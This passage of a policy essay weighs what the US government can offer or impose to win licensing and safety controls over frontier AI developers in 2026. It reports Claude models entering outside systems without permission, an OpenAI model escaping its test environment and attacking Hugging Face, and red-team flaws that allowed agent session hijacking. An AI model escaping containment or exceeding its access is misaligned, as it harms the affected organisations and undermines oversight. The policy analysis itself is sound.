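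Security help can therefore make developers secure more easily than it can persuade them to accept licensing. Better security would still help licensing somewhat, because inspectors would know where the weights were and who could reach them, and a regulator could handle a developer's secrets more safely if both sides already had cleared staff. But if theft would do as much harm as the example assumes, Congress has a strong case for requiring good security and giving the help to every developer that needs it.

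### Knowledge that a developer may not have

Developers could also use classified information to test whether their models give dangerous answers. A model asked about a step in building a nuclear weapon might confidently give an answer that is nonsense, from a textbook, or close to a real secret. Information on weapons design is Restricted Data, so an engineer without clearance can't lawfully compare the answer with the secret version, and the developer may be unable to tell whether its model is dangerous.

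Anthropic has worked with the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, whose specialists began testing Claude models for nuclear weapons knowledge in April 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had also built a classifier, an automatic filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who built the filter from the list without seeing the classified information behind it.

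Anthropic reported that the filter sorted about 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests, though people working for a determined weapons programme would word their questions more carefully than those in most test conversations. Anthropic could hardly have built such a filter alone, because nobody outside the government could have confirmed that it flagged the right things.

The arrangement gave the NNSA early knowledge of what the models could do, but no power to stop their release. The agency probably could not have demanded that power, because refusing to help would have left a widely used model without the filter, and the NNSA exists partly to keep weapons knowledge from spreading. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could benefit without making any promise to the government.

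Nuclear secrets are also worth less to AI companies than they were to electricity companies in the 1950s, which needed the AEC's data to design something they could sell. An AI developer can't sell its knowledge of how bombs work. The information might save it from a scandal or lawsuit, which is useful but probably not worth delaying every new model by two months.

### The executive order of June 2026

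The Trump administration has tried to organise this kind of cooperation on cyberattacks, where the dangerous skill is finding and exploiting flaws in software. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden, describes the order that President Trump signed on 2 June.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during that time.

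After the 30 days, the order envisions a limited release to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together. Federal agencies and operators of essential services, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, may also get the model. This would let them find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. The Treasury was to set up a separate clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

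All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi and colleagues point out that a developer that stays out faces no penalty, but may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources and join the trusted partners. These benefits are inducements, though the order doesn't present them that way.

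These benefits may not be large enough to make up for the delay. In the earlier example, delay costs a developer $500 million a month, so the full 30 days would cost about that much. A developer with big defence contracts might consider that a fair price for staying on good terms with the government. One that sells mainly to consumers would get little in return, unless it feared a worse alternative.

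Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave developers reason to fear something worse by imposing its restrictions on Anthropic's models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under the June order, so they keep their other powers, and Congress can still pass a licensing law. Levi and colleagues think the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

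### Agreements with CAISI and the August framework

CAISI was testing models by agreement well before the order. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but no power to delay a release.

Governments can also provide security help by having skilled officials test developers' products. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company got expert work for free, and the officials learned how a new kind of product could fail. Both sides therefore have a reason to continue, as long as the tests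 don't delay a release.

The framework that followed the June order is harder to judge because the government has not published it. On 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. Many details of the process were still confidential.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published test of hacking skills could show attackers which weaknesses the NSA considers most useful, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on its questions. These reasons do not apply to the testing procedure. An examination board can keep its questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the rules for appeals.

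Secrecy about the procedure favours large developers. Levi and colleagues advise companies to prepare for the classified tests by identifying the staff they will need, including people with security clearances. OpenAI or Google can hire former officials who already understand the system. A start-up may have nobody who can lawfully read the test its model has failed, and if it wasn't consulted on the framework, it may not know what to prepare. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging how strict the tests are.

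The NSA's influence may also go well beyond voluntary testing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of it. He doesn't identify the models or explain what legal power officials used, so it is unclear how often developers could have refused.

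If the account is right, some developers might accept a formal licence in return for very little, since clear rules and a deadline would improve on their current situation. To make that offer, a government would first have to admit what it was already doing.

### When the company has the secret

In cryptography, companies rather than governments have recently had secrets to share. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two new attacks that researchers found with one of the company's models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic could publish the attacks because neither threatened any system in use.

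Later discoveries were more sensitive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods. They had promptly told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

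According to VandeHei, the private conversations began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials worried that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause it. Anthropic's research has been on hold since October and Google's has been at a near standstill since November, according to Reuters sources quoted by Geo News. OpenAI has also paused its research.

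The same sources say the NSA is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The government has less legal control here than it had over nuclear energy. Restricted Data can cover nuclear weapons information no matter who produces it. Ordinary classification generally applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, which does not include a company's own mathematics. Officials rarely require clearances for theoretical science. Such a rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s, which ultimately failed.

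Sam Altman supports the government's role, saying on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest was so strong, and that officials were right to decide who sees what and when. The joint statement that his company signed was less supportive, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not.

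Anthropic has already lost nearly two months of work to the pause, according to one of the Reuters sources, who also noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this kind of research. But the 90-day estimate is for models in general, and a Chinese team might take much longer to rediscover the results than to steal them. A short pause while companies improve their security and replace vulnerable systems is easier to defend than a permanent restriction.

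So far the government appears to have given the companies nothing in return for reporting their findings, whether an indemnity, a subsidy or a place on federal land. The companies had their own reasons to report them, because their systems and their customers' systems rely on the same cryptography, and only a government can press a whole country to replace it quickly.

The proposed rules could weaken those reasons. One source told Reuters that the government may classify some foreign cryptographers' work, leaving them unable to read it. A developer that expects to lose control of its discoveries, and perhaps the use of some of its best researchers, might not test its models for such abilities at all. The NSA's right to see findings first would then be of no use, because there would be no findings to see. To keep companies testing, the agency might have to offer incentives such as quick clearances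 for foreign researchers or a firm date after which companies could publish.

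## A single national rulebook and relief from antitrust law

Congress could also offer to replace separate state rules with one federal rulebook, and to let rival AI developers agree to slow down without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. Neither offer requires public money, land or a security clearance. Developers have asked for both, so these may be the offers they want most. In 2026 Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft bill that would override some state laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver.

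The offers cost the Treasury nothing, but preemption takes protection away from people in states with stricter laws, and an antitrust waiver could leave customers with less competition.

### Floors, ceilings and laws not yet written

The state laws most at risk are the frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), which require safety frameworks and incident reports.

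A federal floor sets minimum requirements that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling bars states from demanding more. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Developers would still have to meet the 72-hour deadline in those two states if the federal rule were a floor, but would have 15 days everywhere if it were a ceiling.

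The three laws are similar, so a single rulebook would save developers only a modest amount of duplicated work. They would gain more from a ban on future, stricter state laws. In an invented example, replacing the three laws saves a developer $10 million a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that a large state passes its own licensing law, which would cost the developer $1.2 billion. Ruling that out would be worth about $325 million over three years and about $780 million over ten. Even the smaller sum is more than the $300 million that the developer in the earlier example needed to accept a federal licence when it saw a 75% chance that licensing would become compulsory.

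Congress can use preemption as an inducement only once, because a developer that already has permanent preemption has no reason to accept a licence to get it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have given developers preemption without imposing federal safety duties in return. The vote left Congress able to offer preemption in exchange for licensing.

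### Three federal proposals

In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senators were negotiating a third measure in September.

| Proposal | What it demands | What it grants | Status |
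|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and reviews by licensed outside verifiers | A three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, plus registration and compliance with emergency orders to suspend a model | A permanent bar on certain state safety rules, and limits on other federal restrictions | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
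| Senate measure | A duty to design products to prevent catastrophes, and a government power to block unsafe models | An override of state AI laws, and a right to challenge a block in court | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would remove. Her office said the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three.

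The line between development and use is hard to draw. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a law could be harder to classify if it required changes to how a company trains or tests a chatbot before release.

Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group ARI, objected that the draft would turn the states' floor into a "federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so preemption alone evidently did not satisfy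 everyone in the industry.

The July FRONTIER Act is stricter than the June draft in several places where the draft was weaker than state law. It shortens the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Unlike the draft, it also counts a model's deception of its own developer as an incident if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to register and name their major owners.

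In return, its preemption is permanent but covers fewer subjects. States could not impose new catastrophic-risk duties on developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate the companies that use AI and apply general laws that do not target developers. California's law on training data would therefore probably survive. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules.

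Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the three frontier safety laws. The bill's wording is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A court might have to decide whether an obligation a state imposed in 2025 counts as new.

The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to get approval before they release a model, if the purpose of the requirement is to reduce catastrophic risk. It would not create a federal licence for developers or give any federal official the power to require one.

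### A veto with a deadline

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control.

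The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. That order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Violators could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could face ten years in prison.

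Those are strong powers, but they amount to a veto rather than a licence, because a developer could release a model unless the Secretary acted.

The bill also offers developers protection from the federal government. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other restriction on that ground. After the Commerce Department's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, developers might value this protection as much as preemption. But officials could still act under other laws for other reasons, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

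Another weakness is that Commerce officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the federal duties would not cover those models. States might not be able to regulate them either. The bar on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models, so the bar's effect on state rules for smaller models is uncertain.

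The Senate measure could be closer to a licence. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. If companies or their chosen evaluators ran the tests instead, officials who could block a release might rarely learn of a reason to do so.

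### The draft that Anthropic had to disown

In June Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI regulation without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent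 danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

The casualty and damage figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's list of dangers leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own models in June without meeting any such published test.

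The criticism came largely from people who had expected Anthropic to support strong rules. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company long associated with safety and now on the defensive. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said congressional offices had wanted to know how the company's June framework would look as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill show what they are asking for, so the draft suggested that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise.

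Amodei responded on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that he had not read the draft, that his staff had gone beyond their intended task, and that the preemption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying.

The episode is some evidence of what a developer may ask for in private, though an opening draft in a negotiation is a poor guide to what it would finally accept. Anthropic's draft would give the government a narrow power to block models, with preemption as part of the exchange. Preemption is valuable enough that Congress could ask for much more in return.

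### Permission to slow down together

Amodei requested antitrust relief for a different reason. In September he argued that AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, and that safety work needed time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each developer admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

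Antitrust law causes difficulty for agreements between developers. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a simple deal between rivals to limit output, whatever their motives. People who lose money as a result can sue for three times their losses. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

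The earlier example shows why a cautious developer might want a waiver. Delaying a model for two months costs it $1 billion if rivals release theirs on schedule, but only $200 million if they wait too, so permission to coordinate would save it $800 million. A developer with no interest in safety might also want a waiver, because companies that have agreed to release fewer new models face less pressure to cut prices or improve their products.

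That second motive worries the Trump administration. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

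Ferguson's point about the combination matters because outsiders can usually take customers from companies that agree to hold back, which puts pressure on the agreement. A licence that newcomers could not get would remove that pressure. A government that offered an antitrust waiver in exchange for accepting licensing would create this combination, so it would have to make sure that capable newcomers could get licences.

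OpenAI took a different view of the law. Sam Altman said the company would not wait for a waiver. By mid-September it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

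Companies can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A 2015 law already lets them share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended that law through fiscal 2035. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrow exemption for AI developers that share threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). ProMarket reports that the Justice Department and the FTC asked in February for views on new guidance about collaboration between competitors.

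Sharing a warning about a hacker is much easier to defend in court than agreeing when to release the next model. OpenAI and Amodei may therefore both be right, OpenAI that companies need no waiver for most safety work and Amodei that they need one to coordinate a slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether companies that slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection.

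By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark about not waiting. The case may fail, because calling for an agreement is not the same as making one, but even a weak case can make companies cautious about what they discuss with rivals.

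The government could avoid much of this dispute by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey the same federal rule have not made an agreement with each other. If every leading developer had to wait two months for a licence, each would save the same $800 million compared with waiting alone, and officials rather than competitors would decide how long the delay lasted. A waiver is therefore more useful before Congress passes a licensing law than as a reward for accepting one.

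In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Congress could limit a waiver to named safety subjects, require an official to attend, and set an end date. These limits would make it harder for companies to move from discussing dangerous capabilities to discussing prices.

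### Legal certainty in Europe

The European Union has already offered AI developers simpler compliance in return for specific commitments. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways would have.

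Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €200 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €6 billion. The chance of compulsion in the participation condition is therefore already 100%, so a small reduction in paperwork and uncertainty may be enough to persuade a company to sign.

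Most leading Western developers signed the code. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta published the weights of many of its models, but this alone does not explain its refusal, since Mistral also published weights and signed. Meta's stated reason, that the document itself is uncertain, is more useful to a government designing an inducement because it shows why a promise of legal certainty may be worth little to a company.

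The code does not show that developers would accept a licence for the same reward. Signatories assess and reduce serious risks and report to officials, but they do not need permission to release a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model whether or not the developer has signed the code.

### Who could afford the rules

A single rulebook can still favour the companies that helped to write it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers could not enter the market. It argues that safety rules could restrict open-source models in the same way. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily.

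Amodei replied in August that the effect depends on what a regulation contains. He said his company works hard to propose rules that would hold back the frontier developers themselves, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted rules only for a small class of the most powerful models, but noted that their companies already had the lawyers and security teams needed to comply.

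The FRONTIER Act shows how a law can limit the burden on smaller companies. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period only have to register, report, and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Other developers of frontier models have even lighter duties.

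Suppose complying with the most demanding tier costs a developer $200 million a year, as in the earlier example. A company that just qualified for that tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so compliance would equal 6% of its AI spending. If Congress applied the same rules to a company that had just reached the middle tier, the figure would be 60%. Size thresholds therefore address much of the objection about cost, but they do less for a start-up that expects to grow, because its investors will factor in the future compliance cost.

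Exempting small developers through thresholds also does not make their models less dangerous. The Secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act would cover every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. A small company that had published its model's weights might be unable to comply with an order to suspend the model.

Preemption also makes regulatory capture easier because fewer legislatures can correct a mistake. A company that persuades one state to weaken its rules must still obey the other states' rules. Under a federal ceiling, it needs to persuade only Congress or one agency. An expiry date, such as the three-year limit in the June draft, would force Congress to reconsider. The FRONTIER Act has no such date, so states would have to wait for Congress to change the law even if the federal regulator stopped enforcing it.

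## Control without payment: pledges, compulsion and trust

A government may not have to offer developers something in return for every control it wants. In the autumn of 2026 the leading American developers signed a safety accord that set out no reward for signing, and Dario Amodei asked Congress for rules stricter than any it had passed. Congress could also require a licence by law, and the executive branch can put pressure on a company without such a law.

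### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that frontier developers should set up:

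1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from breaking into outside computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

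None of the layers gives officials any power over a model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

A company needs no inducement to accept a control that adds almost no burden, and signing the accord added little. The companies had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, and Illinois lawmakers had already voted to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers.

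Signing may even have been profitable. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. All three had reason to expect new laws. The participation condition assumed that a company's choice does not change the chance of compulsion, but a public pledge might lower it. If a compulsory licence would cost a developer $1.2 billion, a pledge that cut the chance of compulsion from 75% to 65% would be worth $120 million.

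The text mentions that laws or regulations might follow, and the people involved disagreed about how much remained to be done. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord is still some evidence that developers will let outsiders inspect their safeguards without being paid. Such inspections could be useful because a developer can be wrong about whether a safeguard works. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, another AI company, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. But a company that dismissed its auditor next year would face no legal penalty under the accord, and none of the six agreed to wait for an official's permission.

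### What Amodei asked for

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went much further than the accord. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

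Anthropic also took some steps alone. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and it now promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

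Six weeks is a serious delay in an industry where, as Amodei notes, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the earlier example's $500 million a month, the delay would cost about $700 million, more than twice the inducement the hypothetical developer needed when it saw a 75% chance of compulsion. The real cost to Anthropic may be much lower, because it chose the timing and gained better security. Anthropic could also end the delay whenever it liked, unlike a company waiting for a licence.

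Critics were less impressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called it hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

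Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. Over six generations, that would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The difference between what Anthropic will do alone and what it would accept for everyone fits the earlier example, in which a delay harms a developer far less when its rivals must wait too.

In his essay, Amodei also rejects two inducements that governments might offer. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor, and he says complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's overall safety standards badly inadequate. The draft bill that Anthropic's staff had shown lawmakers did include preemption of state law, so the company's public position is not a reliable guide to what it would seek in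 negotiations.

A request for regulation can be sincere and still help the company that makes it. Amodei says Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Rivals then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers sometimes respond in the same way. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, but one morning's price is weak evidence.

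*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. One developer's willingness does not show that the others would accept the same rules without payment, and a law would have to cover them all.

### A shutdown order

Congress can pass such a law without the companies' agreement. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", a means of shutting them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.

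The bill relies on penalties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

In the earlier example, a month without a new model costs the developer $500 million, or nearly $17 million a day. A fine of $20 million a day would therefore make disobeying slightly more expensive than obeying, though a richer developer might prefer to pay. The smaller fine, $60 million a month, would probably be enough to get the switch installed, because building one should cost far less than that.

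Like the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, this would be a veto rather than a licence. Officials would also have to learn of the emergency in time. The bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and the public learned of it from the two companies. A shutdown order would be no use against copies of the weights that thieves had already taken abroad.

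Congress could let officials refuse a model's release in the same way, and senators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models. The government would still need the companies' help to run the tests well.

### Pressure under existing law

The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic's models were export controls, which limit which foreign people and companies may receive a technology. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on one of the models. Anthropic shut out all users, not just foreign nationals, saying it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

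That pressure was powerful but clumsy. A developer that could check nationality would have lost only its foreign users and employees, and Americans could have gone on using a model that officials considered unsafe. Export controls restrict who can receive a model, so they are a poor way to make its developer test it better. They may also face a constitutional challenge, as the encryption controls did in the 1990s.

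Emergency production powers under the Defense Production Act could move data centres up the queue for turbines, but they are more useful for obtaining a product than for keeping one off the market. The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report large training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

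Officials might try to use the Act to make a developer supply a model on the government's terms. It is much less clear that they could make the developer retrain the model, which might be necessary before a model trained to refuse certain tasks would do them. An emergency also does not give a president unlimited power over industry. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

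As a customer, the government can also put conditions in a contract and buy elsewhere if the company refuses them, but this gives it only as much influence as its business is worth to the company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The developer in the earlier example loses that much in 12 days of delay, so it would not accept a two-month wait just to keep such a contract. In 2026 the department made a much larger threat.

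### The dispute over Claude

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove the bans in its terms on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

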